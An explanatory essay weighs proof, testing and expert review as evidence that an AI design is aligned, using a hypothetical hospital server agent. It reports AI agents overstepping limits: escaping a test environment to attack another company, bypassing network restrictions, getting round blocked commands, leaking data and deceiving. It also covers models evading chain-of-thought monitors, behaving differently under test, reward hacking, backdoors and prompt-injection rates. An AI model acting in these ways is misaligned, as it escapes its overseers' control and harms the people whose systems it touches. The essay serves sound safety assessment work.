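# Proof, demonstration or community review: what should count as showing that an AI design is aligned?

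## What it means to show that an AI design is safe enough

Before a company deploys an advanced AI system, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of its own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. A model with highly dangerous capabilities can't be deployed until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about what kind of evidence should be enough, and how much of it is needed. Some accept only a mathematical proof. Others rely on tests, or on the failure of expert critics to find a fault. Many would now combine all of these in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence,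 that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

Alignment is the property that an AI system acts as its developers and users intend and does not pursue aims of its own against them. Some writers, such as Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also include how well a model adheres to human values and ethics. This is a stronger requirement, because a system can do what its user intends and still do something wrong. Assurance means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, and also the work of producing that confidence. The property must first be stated in a specification, which says precisely what the system must or must not do. "Never delete a file without a named person's approval" comes close to a specification because an engineer can check each deletion against it, whereas "Behave responsibly" is too vague to check.

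Deployment means putting a system to real use, and it begins before any public launch. Companies use their own models internally, often for months, before releasing them to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, has separate protections for each stage: closed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model, and defences against misuse and misalignment at scale once customers have it. Internal use carries its own risks, since OpenAI's employees can at that stage give a model access to the wider internet and to their Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy.

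### The server agent

To compare the standards on the same case, suppose a developer has built an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to maintain a hospital group's computers. This server agent installs updates, restarts failed services and manages staff accounts, and it completes one million tasks a year. The developer wants to show that it takes a severe unauthorised action, such as erasing patient records or copying them to a machine outside the group, in fewer than one task in ten million.

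The expected number of severe events in a year is the number of tasks multiplied by the probability per task. For an agent exactly at the limit, that is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.1, or one event every ten years on average. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one severe event is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%, in a year and about 63% over ten years. Independence is a doubtful assumption for software, because one flaw in the agent may show up in hundreds of similar tasks, and the events would then come in clusters.

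### The design and the trained model

Engineers design an AI model by choosing the structure of its network, the data, the training procedure and the scoring rule that rewards some outputs over others. Training then produces the model's weights, which Nolan describes as the settings that a model learns. The same design can yield different models, because changing the random starting point or the order of the data changes the weights. A claim about the design therefore has to cover every model that training might plausibly produce, whereas a claim about a trained model covers only that model. The hospital group would install one particular set of weights, along with permissions, monitoring and human approvals.

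Reading a modern AI model's code tells us very little about how the model will behave. In conventional software, a programmer wrote each rule, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the program can delete records without approval can find the relevant lines. A modern model's code consists mostly of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and it could be identical for a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one. The difference lies in the weights, of which a large model has billions, and no person chose them one by one. Researchers can print out every weight and still be unable to say what the model will do in a new situation.

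Training does not reliably give a system the goals its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, a system receives higher scores for certain results, and training pushes it towards them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article that relays reporting by Axios, explains that when the score misses part of what the researchers want, a model can score well and still not behave as they expected. For example, a server agent scored on closing maintenance requests may learn to repair faults, but it may also learn to bypass an access check that keeps it from closing a request. If the scoring rule looks only at whether the request closed, both behaviours receive the same score.

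### Two ways to decide wrongly

Whoever makes the decision can accept an unsafe system or reject a safe one. If the hospital group accepts a server agent that actually takes one severe action per million tasks, it should expect about one such event a year instead of one a decade. If it rejects an agent that meets the target, it keeps its slower existing arrangement, so updates come later and known security holes stay open longer. If an intruder then gets in through one of those holes, few people will trace the damage back to the decision to reject the agent.

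Given the same evidence, a stricter rule approves fewer dangerous designs but rejects more safe ones. A hospital group that refuses any agent with a single rule violation in testing will stop more of the dangerous agents, but it will also refuse some good ones whose violations were harmless. Reducing both errors together requires better evidence, which takes time to gather. Wrongly rejecting an agent is also easier to undo than wrongly approving one, because the group can approve a rejected agent next year but cannot recall patient records once they have leaked.

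Caution puts developers at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, describes the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as coming "at a real competitive cost". The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These setbacks result from caution, and would count as the result of error only if the extra safety work turned out to be unnecessary, which is hard for an outsider to judge.

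### Proof, demonstration and review

Under the standard of proof, the developer derives the property from stated assumptions. For the server agent, engineers would specify what counts as an unauthorised action and write a world model, a mathematical description of the hospital's machines and what each command does to them. They would then prove that the agent takes no unauthorised action in that model. This is usually called formal verification, and a computer typically checks the proof line by line. The proof establishes only what the theorem states. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with help from a research version of Anthropic's model Claude. It also reports that the communities around the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had formally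 verified the proof. As Exame points out, that check confirms a piece of mathematics and does not show whether the model is safe in other uses.

A demonstration, by contrast, is a record of good behaviour. The developer runs the server agent on a copy of the hospital's network, or under supervision on the real one, and counts the severe unauthorised actions. This tests the same weights that will be deployed, and nobody has to describe a hospital mathematically first. However, the test covers only the situations that the testers set up, which may not be the ones that matter. Rare failures also take a long time to appear. An agent with exactly the maximum permitted rate of severe actions would complete ten million tasks on average before its first one, and the hospital group needs ten years to generate that many tasks.

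Community review treats a safety claim as established once competent critics have tried to refute it and failed. Security engineers and AI researchers from outside the company would receive the developer's argument, the test records and access to the server agent, then look for overlooked ways the agent could take a severe action. Their failure to find one counts for more the harder they tried and the more they could see. Anthropic has begun to provide this sort of access, giving outside evaluators, including the research nonprofit METR, "employee-like access" to its models, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

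### The dispute over Friendly AI

This disagreement predates the systems it now concerns. In the early 2000s the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was writing guidelines for what its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, an AI whose actions are on the whole good for humanity. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003) objected that the guidelines set no rigorous standard for their most important words, such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and that only an already superintelligent machine could apply the institute's full definition of friendliness. Until then, he thought, the wealthy organisations that built AI would define the words to suit themselves. He wanted public regulation, with an agency to monitor development. The institute expected any rules from Congress to be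 unworkable and trusted the most advanced projects to attract the researchers best able to handle the problem. It did ask him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did so.

Ben Goertzel, who went on to lead an open AI project called OpenCog, suggested during that argument that the two sides really disagreed about how quickly the "singularity", the upheaval after machines surpass human intelligence, would develop. His suggestion explains much of what came later. If the change is gradual, developers can build early systems, watch them and correct them. If it is very fast, they may get only one attempt and have to rely entirely on an argument made in advance that the design is safe.

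In 2012 Pei Wang, who was also building a general AI system, expected an intelligent system's goals to change as it learned, so that its education would matter more than its initial goals. He also remarked that his colleagues had left the Friendly AI approach uncriticised because they had ignored it, not because it was beyond dispute. This matters to anyone who relies on expert criticism, because a claim may stand unrefuted only because nobody has examined it.

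At about the same time, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Sotala and a co-author, questioned the institute's plan to perfect a theory before building from it. It argued that teams without the safety requirement would probably finish sooner, that the finished system would contain compromises the proof did not cover, and that the proof itself might be wrong. It favoured a 40% chance of achieving a 40% promise of safety, which multiplies to 16%, over a 10% chance of complete safety. Yudkowsky answered that he had never sought perfect safety. He had seen many schemes whose inventors thought they might have a 40% chance, and he said they had none, because small risks accumulate in a machine that keeps rewriting itself. The figures on both sides were guesses, so comparing them doesn't settle the question, but the exchange showed that the defenders of proof were not asking for certainty.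 A cryptography research assistant who mostly sided with Yudkowsky added an anecdote about a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that was found to be false after a student tried to implement it. If the story is accurate, the reviewers missed an error that an attempt to use the theorem exposed.

Learned components were already complicating the argument. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of a meeting at which Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky questioned Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser. Amodei raised the case of perceptual systems, whose inner workings nobody could follow in detail, and doubted that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was largely content with learned parts that only form beliefs about the world, such as a module that recognises objects, but he worried more about learned parts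 that choose actions, especially actions that change the system itself. When Steinhardt suggested that he was asking for a theorem-prover in place of statistical testing, Yudkowsky said he did not believe such testing could reach even 90% confidence. Muehlhauser drew a comparison with a Mars probe, for which engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others and add spare hardware.

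The industry then took the route that had worried Yudkowsky. In a present-day agent, the same trained network interprets the situation and chooses the next action, so the server agent's commands come directly from weights that nobody can read. Companies also use their models to help build the next ones, which brings back the concern about self-modification in a less direct form. MIRI had hoped for a system built for safety from the start, but developers today have to make the decision about a trained model. Advocates of proof, testing and review all have to explain how their approach would apply to one.

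### Companies begin to hold back models

The question became practical in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. In late September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) cites OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model also scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Jackson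 gave OpenAI credit for holding the first model back but argued that a private company should not be making that choice, which is close to what Hibbard had feared in 2003.

Anthropic's delays came at several points in a model's life. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by then. He said no particular incident had prompted this. Johnson also quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable of their time, until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the internal use of one such model while it strengthened monitoring. Each of these measures needs a rule for when to end it. The evidence for starting a training run can hardly be the same as the evidence for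 a public release, because there is no model to test before training.

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but holds that the right choices can make them very small. The claim about the server agent has the same form but includes a number. More than a delayed launch may soon be at stake. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that certain unreleased models might never reach the public, though Exame notes that neither company has announced such a decision for its next generation. OpenAI now proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards, under shared industry standards, before they pass each new capability threshold. It concedes that interpreting those standards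 "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

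## The case for requiring proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2005 mailing-list comment that proof can stop small risks from adding up when a machine keeps modifying itself. Luke Muehlhauser quoted the comment in a 2014 note to MIRI's 2013 post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Yudkowsky used the example of a computer processor. No known algorithm could prove its design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but a computer can verify a complete proof once people have chosen the intermediate results. He did not claim that this gives certainty, because the axioms might contradict each other without anyone knowing. But if they are consistent, he argued, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten because "there are no independent sources of failure."

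Suppose an AI rewrites part of its own code 100 times, and each rewrite carries an independent 1% risk of a serious fault. The chance that all 100 go well is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 rewrites, it is about one in 23,000. Now suppose each rewrite comes with a machine-checked proof that the new version still meets its specification, and all the proofs rely on the same axioms and checking program. If there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the axioms or the program, there is a 99% chance that every rewrite meets the specification, whether there are 100 or 1,000. The proofs don't protect against faults that the engineers forgot to rule out in the specification, which remain as likely at each rewrite as before.

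Muehlhauser denied in the post that anyone could build an AI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because proofs can contain errors and a formal requirement can leave out something that matters. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase. He pointed to Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme, which people called provably secure because an attacker could break it only by factoring a very large number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the security rests on an assumption. Muehlhauser recommended proof as a complement to testing, and thought that developers might need proofs only for the top control layer of an early general AI.

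He made a much stronger claim about doing without proof: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The post gives good reasons to think that proofs raise confidence, but little direct support for the claim that they are indispensable. That claim depends on Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating risk and on how much is at stake when an AI improves itself.

### World model, specification and verifier

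In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) turned this outlook into a general framework. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut that rate to below 0.4% per decade. Aircraft and nuclear plants have to pass very strict certification, and they think AI systems that could do comparable harm should meet standards at least as strict. The developer would have to supply quantitative evidence that a system meets them.

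"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a guarantee with three components: a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier is a program that checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces a proof certificate that other people can audit.

In symbols, the AI is a policy π, a rule that picks the next action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a forbidden event never occurs. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range. Ideally, the public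 would decide through collective deliberation how much risk to permit.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. Nobody knows, for example, how likely a particular doctor is to type a particular request to the server agent. The model can allow every request she might make, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for each one. This is more demanding than working with averages, but the engineers don't have to predict human behaviour.

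Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | A specification that holds in every possible world, so that no model is needed |
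| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The verifier scale also includes ordinary testing at its lower levels, with a standard set of tests at level 2. The group wants at least level 8, where the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much of the system's behaviour it has not covered. At level 9, it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability is no higher than the stated figure. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case where the bound is zero. A single system can also mix levels,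 with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

A probability bound suits the server agent, since the developer's target is already a rate. Engineers can sometimes calculate such a bound from the failure rates of individual safeguards. If two safeguards each fail at most once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in a million cases. The engineers would also have to justify the assumption of independence, which would be false if both safeguards relied on the same faulty record of who works at the hospital.

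The framework also allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each of the server agent's million tasks a year counts as a step, and the model of the hospital is wrong about one task in a million, the formula guarantees only a 37% chance that the property holds all year, the same figure as for Yudkowsky's 100 unproved rewrites. Risk still accumulates through mismatches between the model and the hospital, even though it no longer accumulates within the proof.

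For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and keeping a trustworthy backup that can bring everything to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period. If it performs about 19,000 tasks in a week, the same error rate leaves at least a 98% chance that the property holds for that week. Weekly approval improves the yearly figure only if someone finds and corrects the world model's mistakes between approvals.

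The framework also has political attractions. Because the developer must write the assumptions down, a regulator or a rival expert can challenge them one at a time. Parties that don't trust each other can check the same certificate, much as countries have relied on inspection to make nuclear treaties acceptable. And once a specification and good verification tools exist, checking the next system should take less work, whereas developers must rerun a thorough set of tests for each new model. These benefits depend on an adequate specification, and most critics focus their objections on that requirement.

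### Finding a proof and checking one

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that AI could find the proofs, and that people would not need to trust the AI that did so. This responds to what was until recently the obvious objection to requiring proof, that nobody could produce enough of them. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so even with only two symbols there are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100, too many to try one by one. Dividing the problem into two proofs of length 50 leaves only about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings to search, which is why both mathematicians and AI models break a hard theorem into smaller ones.

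A program can check a finished proof without any search, by reading each step and confirming that the rules allow it. The checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. A competent programmer can read the whole program in an afternoon. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let an AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker. A sound checker rejects a false proof submitted by a deceptive AI, so nobody has to work out what the AI intended.

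*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains the asymmetry in terms of logic. "This statement has a proof" is a Σ₁ claim. It asserts that something exists, so one example establishes it. "This program never does anything forbidden" is a Π₁ claim about every input and every number of steps. A single bad run refutes it, but no list of good runs establishes it unless the list is known to be complete. A proof of safety is one finite object that a machine can check, yet it establishes the claim for every run.

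AI systems now produce far more mathematical proofs than they did in 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro's best evidence then was a system from Meta that could prove 82.6% of Metamath's theorems, all of which people had already proved. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs formalised in Lean. Yudkowsky hoped in 2005 for an AI that could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician, and this part of the case now looks much stronger. Proof checkers are still fallible, and AI models have helped find bugs in Lean's. The manuscripts also answered problems that someone had already posed, but a hospital has no ready-made theorem for an AI to prove.

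### Opponents cleverer than the tester

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system should pass safety tests before anyone deploys it, but they deny that passing is enough: "Absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence." The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary software in 1970, observing that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

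Taken literally, the slogan goes too far. If the server agent completes ten million test tasks without a severe action, that is evidence against a flaw that shows up once in a thousand tasks. But the argument is much stronger when someone is looking for the flaw on purpose. Testers can estimate how often an accidental fault occurs. An intruder who wants the patient records will look for the one request the testers never tried, and a system that passed ten million tests may fail on it every time. The AI itself could also be the opponent, if it has aims of its own and is better than its testers at finding weaknesses.

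There is some evidence that testing can miss flaws. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also cite research showing that an attacker can give a model backdoors (hidden triggers that make it misbehave) that are cryptographically hard to detect. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated that environment, but according to Kang and Kim the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

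The escape is better evidence against relying on tests than for relying on proof. The agents got out through a package registry, a service for downloading software. In its tests, OpenAI had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could make it send their own requests. Kang and Kim observe that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

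Tegmark and Omohundro also make the stronger claim that proof is probably the only way to avoid catastrophe. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of the axioms has a proof. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof. This is right in principle for a finite machine, because checking every state it can reach would itself be a proof. But a machine with n bits of memory can have 2^n states, and real machines have billions of bits. A safe system might have a proof that nobody will ever find. The lack of a known proof therefore does not show that a system is unsafe, but it does leave the hospital group unable to tell whether it is.

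Tegmark and Omohundro propose avoiding neural networks in most deployed systems. Networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would then translate those methods into ordinary code that carries its own proof. Hardware would run only code that comes with a proof. They call this approach controversial. They also worry that an AI might need human-level ability before it could explain its own knowledge as code, in which case the method could arrive too late. They are more hopeful about having a separate AI analyze the inner workings of the trained network.

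### What to prove about the server agent

For the server agent, the most ambitious theorem would be about the agent itself. Let M be the set of world models that the engineers consider possible, and let Bₜ be the event that the agent takes a severe unauthorised action in task t. The theorem would read:

For every world model in M, every task t and every history h of earlier tasks, P(Bₜ | h) ≤ 10⁻⁷.

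Such a theorem would meet the developer's target directly. Adding the per-task bound over a year's million tasks gives at most a 10% chance of any severe action, even if failures cluster. The earlier figure of 9.5% relied on the doubtful assumption that tasks are independent. The theorem would also cover harm the agent did with permitted commands, such as restoring an old backup over this morning's records.

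To prove it, the engineers would need a specification and a world model that cover the whole hospital group. They would then have to analyse how billions of weights respond to every message that staff, suppliers or intruders could send the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees of even fairly simple software properties require highly specialised labour. Retraining the agent would change the weights and require a new proof. Even a successful proof would not show that the agent is aligned, because the agent could respect the limit on severe actions while working against the hospital in smaller ways.

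### The permission gate

A smaller theorem ignores the weights altogether. The developer puts a short, conventional program, the permission gate, between the agent and the hospital's machines. The gate holds a list of permitted commands, with the arguments and approvals that each one requires. The theorem would read:

The gate forwards a command only if it is on the list and its conditions hold at that moment, whatever sequence of commands the agent sends.

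Engineers can prove this with an invariant, a property that stays true however long the program runs. The invariant here is that every command in the gate's record of executed commands was permitted when the gate passed it on. The record starts empty, so the property holds at the beginning. At each step the gate either refuses the command or, after checking that the list permits it, passes it on and records it, so no step can make the property false. By induction, the property holds after any number of commands. The proof does not depend on what the agent wants or how clever it is, so it remains valid when the developer replaces the model.

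Some working software already has guarantees of this kind. Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what to which resource. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that it denies a request unless at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Cedar's developers proved this in Lean, and *Cedar* (2024) reports that work on this and related proofs uncovered several bugs.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, did something similar for PocketFlow, a small framework for running AI agents. They left the AI's inner workings unspecified, assumed it could return any action, and proved that the framework stays within its rules whichever action it returns. Under those rules, the agent can read files only inside its own workspace, use only the tools on a list and take only a limited number of steps. The proof was manageable because the agent had just four types of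 action, and a maintenance agent would need many more.

The gate theorem does not show that the list is a good one. If the list includes a general command line, through which the agent can run any program, the proof is still correct but protects almost nothing. Smaller mistakes are harder to spot. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a gate with two single-use permissions, one to delete object B and one to delete object A. The gate checks the permission for B first. If someone widens that permission to cover either object, the agent can delete A twice. And if it deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. Tools like theirs can find such sequences automatically, but they can only enforce rules that someone has written.

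A dishonest agent could approve its own requests if the gate relied on the agent's report that an administrator had agreed. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) instead takes its facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, and each approval works once. An agent could still mislead the administrator into giving a genuine approval, so Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness outside their theorem. They also assume that the agent can act only through the gate, which would be false if one hospital server had a forgotten maintenance account.

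If the assumptions hold and every severe action needs a command that is not on the list, the server agent's rate of severe actions is zero, which is below the target. If some permitted commands can also do severe harm, the developer needs other evidence about how the agent uses them. Neither case shows that the agent is aligned, because the theorem would also hold for an agent that tried to erase the records every night and failed.

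A gate can also block useful work, and one that refuses everything would still satisfy the theorem. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LEANGUARD*, using a gate written in Lean and five openly available models. On simulated customer-service tasks, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbade, and the guarded agents made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% with the gate, or to 70.9% when refusals came with an explanation. The formal rules covered only part of the plain-language policy, and an AI judge, which can itself be wrong, still found breaches of that policy in 5.6% of guarded conversations, compared with 9.7% of unguarded ones.

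A second experiment used a much stricter gate that let agents read data but not change it. When attackers gave the agents harmful instructions directly, they succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. The agents' success at legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, although it stayed the same on the telecom tasks, which never required changing data. Nearly everything the server agent does, from installing updates to managing accounts, requires changing something.

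## The case for relying on demonstration

A permission gate limits which commands the server agent can send, but the agent still has to use the permitted ones sensibly. People who rely on demonstration would run the agent to find out whether it does. They argue that engineers have usually made complex machines safe by building early versions, testing them where failures would do little damage, and fixing the problems they found, rather than by reasoning alone before building.

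Commercial aviation is the usual example. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak puts the modern rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, which is close to the server agent's target of one severe action in ten million tasks. Airlines took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold. They know today's accident rate only because they have made so many flights, and nobody could have measured it before the first passengers boarded.

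Barak uses aviation partly as a warning, since AI developers don't have 50 years and a general AI can go wrong in far more ways than a flight can. He still expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so that lessons carry over, and he doubts any safety method that shows no sign of working on today's models. OpenAI gave a similar reason for releasing models step by step in its March 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*. If AI improves continuously, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. Whether they can rely on this depends on how quickly AI develops, which is Goertzel's old question.

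Pei Wang reached a similar position from a theory of intelligence in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). He expected an intelligent system's goals to change with experience, so he thought nobody could design a safe AI, just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He accepted that even a careful education couldn't guarantee safety. He also thought people were unlikely to learn how to make a general AI safe before they understood how to build one. Muehlhauser replied that some problems, such as representing human values coherently, don't depend on the design. He also denied that more research always brings more safety, and asked whether scientists should try to make a dangerous bird flu virus deadlier.

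Wang's argument raises a problem for testing as well as for design. If a system's goals keep changing, it earned last month's clean record with different goals from the ones it has now. Today's models are easier to test than the ones he imagined because developers usually freeze the weights before release, but notes that the server agent keeps from earlier tasks could still change its behavior.

### What each kind of test can show

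A capability evaluation tests whether a system can do a particular kind of harm. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra in this way before its release. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but that no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. A claim that a model cannot do a kind of harm can quickly become outdated. In OpenAI's test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Such a claim can hardly be made about the server agent, because an agent that can restore a backup can also overwrite this morning's records.

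Behavioural evaluations measure whether a system tends to do harm when it has the chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several. In one, a second model blocked the agent's command as unsafe. The agent could stop or look for a safer method, but it failed if it retried much the same command or exploited a gap in the blocking system. In another, testers gave the agent extremely hard hacking challenges and planted a second prize in the surrounding test infrastructure, where breaking in would be cheating. The table shows the share of test runs in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, misbehaved.

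| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused any misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Leaked data in simulated office work | 14.1% | 4.3% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. The testers deliberately chose difficult situations, so the 4.3% leak rate does not estimate how often the model would leak data in a hospital. OpenAI warns that the zeros do not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6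 Sol. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people go on to install. Whether the newer model behaves better therefore depends on the situation.

In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave. This matters for the server agent because it reads messages from staff and suppliers, and an intruder could hide instructions in one of them, which is called indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tried 1,810 of them on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI estimates the attackers' success rate with 15 attempts per scenario at 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

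An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. In OpenAI's own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. If each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who tries 1,000 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9979^1,000, or about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer.

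Researchers can also look inside the model for patterns of activity that accompany behaviors such as deception. Barak regards this as a diagnostic tool, useful for checking which of two training methods produces more deception. He suspects that the concepts inside a network are messy, so any description simple enough to understand will be wrong in some cases. He thought that reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, might prove more robust. That now looks less promising, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to sabotage a task.

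Staged release lets developers continue testing a model in real use. OpenAI first simulated GPT-6 Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and counted about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It then allowed restricted internal use, followed by wider internal use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of outside organisations received the model first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Monitoring at each stage is meant to catch what the earlier tests missed. Barak ranks detection above prevention, because someone seeking dangerous help needs to get past a model's refusals only once but has to avoid detection on every query.

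Detection only helps if somebody can act in time. When one of OpenAI's agents bypassed its network restrictions on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. At a million tasks a year, the server agent starts a task roughly every 32 seconds, so with the same delays it would complete nearly 30 tasks before the alert and nearly 300 more before anyone stopped it.

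### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the server agent completes n independent test tasks without a severe action. If its true probability of a severe action is p per task, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95% confidence, a thousand clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. The exact equation is better for a small number of tests. If Irregular's 15 unsolved challenges were a random sample of well-protected targets, with one attempt at each, the model might still be able to break into as many as 18% of such targets.

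To support the claim about the server agent, the developer needs 3/n = 10⁻⁷, or 30 million clean tests. That would take 30 years of real work at the hospital group. On simulated networks, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish in about seven months at ten minutes a task, which is expensive but possible. It is harder to make the tasks independent and draw them from the same mix that the hospital group will produce. Thirty million small variations on a thousand maintenance requests would be much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

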